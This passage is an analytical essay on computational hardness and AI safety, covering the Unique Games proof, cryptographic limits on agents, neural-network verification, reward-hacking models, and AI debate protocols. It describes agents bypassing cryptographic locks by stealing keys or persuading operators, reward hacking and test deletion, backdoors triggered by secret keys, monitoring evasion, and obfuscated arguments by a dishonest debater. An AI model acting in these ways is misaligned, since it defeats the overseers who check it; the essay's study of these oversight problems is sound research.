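This is 0.878, at an angle of about 134 degrees. The conjecture let researchers rule out any guarantee above 87.8%, whereas without it they could rule out only those above 16/17, or about 94%. Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 that, if the conjecture is true, versions of the same method are the best possible for every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

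OpenAI's AI proved the conjecture, and the company released the proof on October 6, 2026, with a version in Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). OpenAI also released direct proofs of the limits for Max-Cut and the other constraint problems, which do not use the conjecture. As recently as January, the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch had expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*).

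Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the AI proof also prompted three researchers to rush out a milestone result of their own. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) settles a related conjecture in which a rule may leave up to four options instead of one. One consequence is that even if a university's exams can fit into three time slots without a clash, no fast method can always find a clash-free timetable using as many as 100 slots, unless P = NP.

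So the stronger version of the argument is much better supported than it was a year ago, but it still concerns guarantees for every instance. A university may easily find a good timetable for its actual exams and students, and an agent that splits real networks may usually do much better than 87.8%. As late as 2018, researchers had no concrete unique game that known algorithms could not solve easily.

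### Are human values a unique game?

The forum post about the conjecture applied it to "friendly AI", an older name for AI that shares human values. No AI can satisfy everyone completely, because resources are limited and people's values conflict. The post concluded that satisfying people as far as possible is essentially Khot's colouring problem, made harder because human values are also vague and contradictory. The best rules of thumb might then fail badly without anyone noticing.

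Commenters objected that the post gave no reduction. To prove that satisfying people is hard, one would have to turn every unique game into a population whose wishes are easy to satisfy only if the game is easy to solve. Describing people's wishes as a set of constraints is a reduction in the wrong direction, because an easy problem can also be described as a case of a hard one. Sorting a list of numbers is easy, for example, even though it can be described as finding the shortest route through stops along a single street.

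Max-Cut can be reduced to the problem of satisfying people's preferences if we may invent the people. Suppose each person must live in one of two towns and wants to live in a different town from each of their rivals. Granting as many of these wishes as possible is Max-Cut, so no fast method can come close to the optimum for every imaginable population. But as one commenter noted, nobody designed actual human values to defeat an algorithm. Even in the invented case, the AI can always grant 87.8% as many wishes as the best arrangement would.

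Another commenter compared the post's argument to a common misuse of the halting theorem. No method can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but it is easy to write a program that does. Likewise, there may be no general way to satisfy every possible set of constraints, but engineers still build operating systems that have to meet many of them.

Commenters also argued that real problems have structure, since physical networks are mostly local, with few links per node and few crossings. Others replied that circuit design is local too and still produces hard instances. Recent work suggests that the kind of structure matters a lot. In *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) study networks in which no node has more than d links. A fast method can then guarantee a little more than 87.8%, but the improvement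 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, and they prove that no fast method can do much better. (Their proof used the Unique Games Conjecture, so it now needs only the assumption that fast randomised methods cannot solve every NP problem.) But if no two links cross, a polynomial-time method finds the best split exactly.

The conjecture has now been proved, so one objection in the thread, that it might be false, no longer applies. The proof does not supply the missing reduction, which was always the more serious problem.

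### Where hardness does stop an agent

Cryptography is the clearest case of a hard problem that protects people from a clever opponent. It needs problems that are hard on average, because a lock that resists only on rare occasions is useless. The basic ingredient is a one-way function, a function f that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. For every fast method A and a random input x of n bits, the chance

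Pr[ A(f(x)) finds an input that f maps to f(x) ]

must fall below 1/nᶜ for every fixed c once n is large enough. Nobody has managed to prove that such functions exist, even assuming that P ≠ NP.

The NP-hardness of a problem does not guarantee that the instances used in practice are hard. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a cryptosystem on a version of the bag-packing problem, one of Adams's examples of hardness. The sender adds up some of the weights on a public list, and an eavesdropper has to work out which ones. The receiver makes this list by taking secret weights, each larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, and disguising them with modular arithmetic. The puzzle is trivial for anyone who has the secret weights. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise. The general problem remained NP-hard, but lists made this way had a structure that made the puzzle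 easy to solve.

Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that, for some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), random instances are as hard as the worst instances of a related approximation problem. Most hardness theorems lack such a link. Even so, his result does not show that lattice cryptography is secure if P ≠ NP. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) welcomes an AI-produced theorem on the problem of finding the lattice point closest to a given position. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the theorem shows that it is NP-hard to guarantee a point within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance, where n is the number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions that factor is 1.017, whereas the security of lattice cryptosystems depends on such problems staying hard for factors of roughly n or more.

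When the assumptions hold, hardness gives strong protection. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a billion billion of them every second would need 11 trillion years to try them all. Approximation doesn't help, because with a well-designed cipher a key that is wrong in one bit is as useless as a random one. A power station that accepts only commands with a valid digital signature can therefore stop a very capable agent from forging commands.

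However, the agent may not need to forge anything. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained protected data without solving the underlying mathematics. It has intercepted computers in the post to add bugs, tapped cables between data centres, and introduced a back door into a standard for generating random numbers. An AI could similarly steal the station's signing key or persuade an operator to sign. Adams's proposal to build boxes out of hard problems makes sense for harms that an agent can cause only by solving such a problem. It gives no protection where the agent can bypass the problem, or where no hard problem stands in the way, as when a trading agent causes a crash with legitimate orders.

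Adams's claim that hardness holds for any solver, however clever, is true of a proved theorem, but cryptography relies on assumptions. Much of the evidence for these is that able people have tried and failed to break them, which is weaker evidence that an opponent better at mathematics than people would fail too. In 2016, Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* listed the Unique Games Conjecture and a strong form of ETH among the assumptions that researchers could not be sure of but were unlikely to disprove soon. In October 2026 AI proved the conjecture and refuted ETH, which also refuted the strong form.

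### What a theorem has to supply

We can use a hardness theorem to predict an agent's failure only if the theorem is about the problem the agent must solve. For example, a proof that it is hard to find the most damaging attack on a power grid does not apply to an agent that needs only a working attack, or that can achieve the same result by bribing an engineer.

An argument from hardness also depends on the distribution of instances. Random 3-SAT problems with two clauses per variable are usually easy. At around 4.26 clauses per variable, where about half of large random instances have a solution, they become much harder for known methods. Whether random 3-SAT is hard therefore depends on how the instances are generated, and nobody has specified the distribution of problems that a general-purpose agent will meet. Cryptographers avoid this difficulty by choosing the distribution themselves.

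Realistic problem sizes matter just as much, and theorems about growth can provide no information about them. Xie notes that the Unique Games proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a game whose size is a fixed power of the original, but the power grows like a tower of exponents as one of the proof's parameters shrinks. A tower of four 2s is already 65,536, and with that power a puzzle of length 10 would become a game of size 10^65,536. The proof is still a valid polynomial-time reduction, but it gives no reason to expect that a game of a million nodes would be hard to solve. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), Dias and Lima found the same limitation in theorems about fast algorithms, such as the refutation of ETH.

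Finally, how much harm hardness prevents depends on how much the agent loses by falling short of the optimum. Suppose an agent is looking for the set of power lines whose failure would cut off the most people, and the best set would cut off 10 million. If hardness holds the agent to 88% of the optimum, 8.8 million people still lose power. If the agent is instead bidding against a rival for control of the grid, and a plan 1% worse than the rival's loses the contract, the same shortfall leaves it with nothing. The approximation ratio is the same in both cases, so predicting the harm requires a model of what the agent gains from an imperfect plan, which complexity theory does not provide.

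## Does computational hardness prevent people from checking these systems?

Computational hardness can also hinder the people who oversee an agent. To find out whether an agent hacks its reward, or whether its proxy overrates a disastrous plan, they have to search a huge range of situations for cases where this happens. Several recent papers conclude from theorems about this task that nobody can certify an advanced AI system as safe. Some of the theorems concern the number of computing steps required, some hold however long a computer runs, and others concern the amount of information that people have to collect or exchange.

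### Checking every input to a network

Many neural networks consist mainly of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The developers of a drone steered by such a network might want to prove that the network never recommends turning towards a nearby aircraft. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can break such a rule is NP-complete when the rule is expressed as linear limits on the network's inputs and outputs. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one input and one output.

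A violation is easy to confirm once someone finds it. Each ReLU is either on or off, and if we fix which ones are on, the network becomes a linear function whose worst output a computer can find quickly. But 300 ReLUs can have up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, because a solver can rule out huge groups of patterns at once.

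Some questions are harder than this, such as whether a single sticker could make a network misread every road sign. Even if someone shows us the sticker, we still have to check it on all the signs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places questions about whether one thing works in every case a level above NP.

Language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of a text. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified kind in which each attention unit looks at exactly one position. They proved that deciding whether two such transformers always agree is EXPSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory, so no polynomial-time method exists for it, even if P = NP. They also cite a proof that verification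 is undecidable for transformers with ordinary attention and unlimited numerical precision.

The result for ReLU networks assumes P ≠ NP, so the refutation of ETH does not affect it. Like the other hardness theorems, it covers the worst case. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid advances in practical verification, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that researchers have done little work on verifying transformers.

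Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no checker can be sound, complete and fast all at once when it must cover every possible input, but that any two of these properties are achievable. A sound checker never passes an unsafe system, and a complete checker never rejects a safe one. For example, a slow solver can be sound and complete, and a fast one can be sound if it sometimes answers "don't know".

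Agarwal's experiment is weak evidence that computational hardness prevents people from checking these systems. It used a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. Interval bound propagation, a fast, sound method, certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square and failed on those covering 64% or more. It failed because the method is crude, not because of NP-hardness. The 32 ReLUs are in a single layer, so they divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each. A laptop could therefore settle the question exactly in about a second.

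### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever launch a missile. If one could, we could take any harmless program and write a new one that runs it to the end and then launches a missile. The new program would launch the missile exactly if the original one stops, so the algorithm could decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

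Computational hardness does not rule out proving a particular system safe. People often infer that it does, which is the same mistake as the misuse of the halting theorem in the last section. For example, a program that only prints the time never launches a missile, and a short look at its code is enough to prove this. Developers need a proof only for the program they want to use, and they can discard designs they cannot analyse.

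The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Agarwal points out that it therefore doesn't apply to language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8 billion) states, so for real computers the obstacle is again computing time.

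In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system that rewrites itself will stay safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

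This argument makes the same mistake about changes that others make about programs. No method can judge every possible change, but a designer could build a system that installs a change only after a small, permanent checker confirms the proof of safety that comes with it. Such a system could change many times and keep its certificate. It would have to reject some safe changes, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about programs have no proof in a given formal system. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, called proof-carrying code, but counts it as a sacrifice of generality. That may be right, but the system could still install any change that came with a valid proof.

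### What testers and overseers can learn

A tester who sees only a system's outputs cannot know what it does on inputs nobody has tried, and a faster computer doesn't help. Agarwal turns this into a theorem about all fast checkers. In the paper's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests elsewhere cannot tell them apart. However, a single test at 0.05 can, and anyone who can open the system can read the threshold. The theorem limits only people who test a system from the outside and cannot examine its weights.

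Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on what matters. There are N agents and M objectives, each of which gives every possible situation a value between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi states that in some cases any procedure needs a number of bits at least proportional to

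M × N² × log(1/ε)

Since this counts bits and not computing steps, extra computing power cannot reduce it.

The proof in Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives each agent a private number for each objective and makes the objective depend on the sum of the agents' numbers. Two agents need about log(1/ε) bits to agree, and the proof multiplies this by the number of pairs. But one message can help many pairs reach agreement. The agents could pass a running total around the group and then announce the result, using a number of bits that grows only slightly faster than N, the number of agents. The factor N² therefore seems too large for this example. The factor M, the number of objectives, is better justified because the private numbers for different objectives are unrelated.

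Even as stated, the bound is small unless the number of objectives or agents is enormous. For 1,000 objectives, ten agents and ε = 1%, it is about 83 kilobytes, ignoring the constant factor. Real values also overlap, so learning about one often reveals something about another. Nayebi gives much larger figures for agents with limited computing power, including one that far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper limit on what one procedure needs, so a better procedure might need far less.

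Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are very many situations. The theorem behind this is about sampling. If two agents disagree only about a situation that comes up once in a million samples, they need about a million samples to notice. Random tests are therefore likely to miss rare failures, but the theorem does not cover agents that seek out those failures or overseers who look for them directly. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating tests on the most dangerous situations. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* suggests corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction, as a target narrow enough to be feasible.

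*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. Wang and Huang assume that the quality of an agent's work has several parts, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that effort is limited, and that the agent responds to the evaluation. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into at least some of the unmeasured parts, and that the result is worse than the best possible.

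Suppose a coding agent divides 100 units of effort between passing tests, which its developers measure, and security, which they do not. The two matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The number λ measures how far the agent follows the score instead of what the developers want. If the score gives passing tests its true weight, the model predicts:

| λ | Effort on tests | Effort on security | Total value lost |
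|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |

The loss is never zero when λ is above 0, but it can be tiny. Developers can also reduce it by giving less reward for what they measure. With λ = 0.5, cutting the weight on tests to a fifth would bring the division of effort to 59 and 41. The model assumes that effort never does harm, so it covers neglect but does not cover sabotage, such as an agent deleting its tests.

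Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If every pair matters, ten tools give 55 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with 100. This assumes each thing needs a separate check. A test of the final result can cover many interactions at once, although it may not show which one failed.

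### From worst cases to "impossible"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that making AI safe through machine learning is logically impossible. One of its main theorems is that deciding whether a system that reads m bits of input has no unsafe responses is coNP-complete. A single bad input is therefore quick proof that a system is unsafe, but there may be no quick proof that it is safe.

Yao argues that this matters in practice because society will demand failure rates of one in a billion or less. But the theorem applies only to tolerances below 2^(−m) for an m-bit input, a limit that shrinks as the input gets longer. For 30 bits, about four characters of text, the limit is already just under one in a billion. For 100 bits it is about 8 × 10^(−31). So the theorem does not show that a failure rate of one in a billion is hard to check in a system that reads a whole sentence. About three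 billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the system meets that rate. That is a lot of tests, but the number does not grow exponentially with the length of the input.

Random tests are informative only about inputs like those tested. Yao replies that capable agents and attackers search for the exceptions, so the worst case is what matters. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) agrees that safety research must limit the worst outcomes, not the average ones. KataGo's losses support this view, because they came against a strategy that hardly any normal opponent would use.

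If a bad input is too hard for overseers to find, an attacker with similar computers will struggle to find it too, unless someone has planted it. Yao describes a system that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret cryptographic key. Whoever built the system can trigger the misbehaviour at any time, while a tester would have to break the encryption to discover it. Here the hardness helps the attacker, and it is not limited to the worst case.

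Yao's other arguments are weaker. One is that safe networks have zero volume in the space of all networks, so training will almost never find one. But the proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. If so, a network with some margin to spare stays safe when its weights change slightly, so the safe networks around it have volume. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold. Another argument, that safe behaviour is extremely rare, depends on assuming that only one function is safe. If a rule only forbids answering "yes" to one particular question, half of all yes-or-no functions obey it.

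Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, grants that worst-case theorems leave open whether restricted systems are easy to verify, but argues that they are the right standard for a general guarantee. They are the right standard for a procedure that has to certify every system in every setting. But they do not rule out a guarantee for one system that its developers designed to be verifiable, so the title's claim that alignment is not solvable is stronger than the theorems support.

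The paper has better evidence that does not depend on verifying whole networks. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Experiments have also found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know about it. And even a system that fails once in a billion uses would fail about ten times a day if people used it ten billion times a day.

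*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) also concludes too much from a worst-case result. Suppose an AI must follow rules such as "be helpful" and "protect privacy", each with two possible readings, and some readings conflict. Young proves that deciding whether any consistent set of readings exists is NP-complete, and infers that an AI that answers quickly cannot have checked its rules completely. But three ambiguous terms have only eight combinations, and ordinary software usually solves 3-SAT problems with 100 variables in a fraction of a second, so a quick answer is not evidence that the AI skipped the check.

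### Building systems that people can check

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. For example, a computer can check a formal proof step by step, even if the proof was hard to find. Overseers could require an AI to supply a machine-checkable proof with any program or plan it proposes, and reject anything that comes without one. They would not need to understand how the AI found the program or plan.

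People checking a system would still need to state what the proof has to establish. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. A valid proof can rule out search error in the check, but evaluation error remains, as with the Korean tour, whose walking times might be wrong.

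Developers can make the task smaller by checking only part of the system. For example, a large network might suggest settings for a power station while a short program blocks any setting outside safe limits. Developers then need to prove only the short program correct. Software engineers have verified longer programs. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says.

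*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes a similar approach to software built around language models. One of its certificates covers how sensitive the system's numerical representation of a text is to edits. This certificate is never wrong where it applies, but it requires a condition that held for only 20 to 30% of short adversarial queries, compared with 98 to 100% of long paragraphs.

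### Debate between AIs

Some questions have no short proof that a person could check. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges.

Suppose one AI states the sum of a million numbers. It must then split the list in half and give a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. The other AI picks a half to dispute, and the first must split that one in turn. After 20 rounds they are down to a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge can therefore catch a lie about the whole list by doing only 20 small additions and that lookup.

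Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time could decide any question in PSPACE through debate. With a single argument and no opponent, the judge could decide only questions in NP. PSPACE includes planning from a list of facts and actions, so a person could in principle judge whether some sequence of actions leads to a disaster. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

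Perfect play in a debate can take exponential time, which no real AI has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, addresses this with a version in which the honest AI can win using polynomial computation even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. Nayebi objects that this leaves out problems whose solution cannot be written as a reasonably short series of steps that people can check, and that debate relies on correct, unbiased judges.

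### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe how a dishonest AI can make an argument with so many steps that its opponent cannot find the flaw, despite knowing there is one.

For example, suppose an AI claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, only one or two of these claims are false, and finding a false one would take much of the work of factoring the number, which cryptographers assume is infeasible at that size. An opponent who disputes a range at random will almost always pick a true claim and lose. The opponent could still win by using a quick test that proves a number is not prime without finding a factor, but other false claims may have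 no such shortcut.

The judge can't just reject every long argument that the opponent calls flawed, because a correct argument would look the same. The dishonest AI doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so it may need no more computing power than its opponent.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied with a new kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a part and argue that its assigned probability is too high or too low.

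The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of 100 parts is false and neither AI can tell which, the estimator can give each part a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are right on average, so the prover has no good way to attack any of them. If the parts were independent, the whole claim would have only a 37% chance of being true, and the judge has no reason to accept it.

The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. A correct argument with 100 essential steps can be unstable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of the whole claim from 37% to 90%. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that doesn't depend on so many steps all being right. Some true claims may have no such argument, and nobody knows how many of the claims that matter for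 safety are among them.
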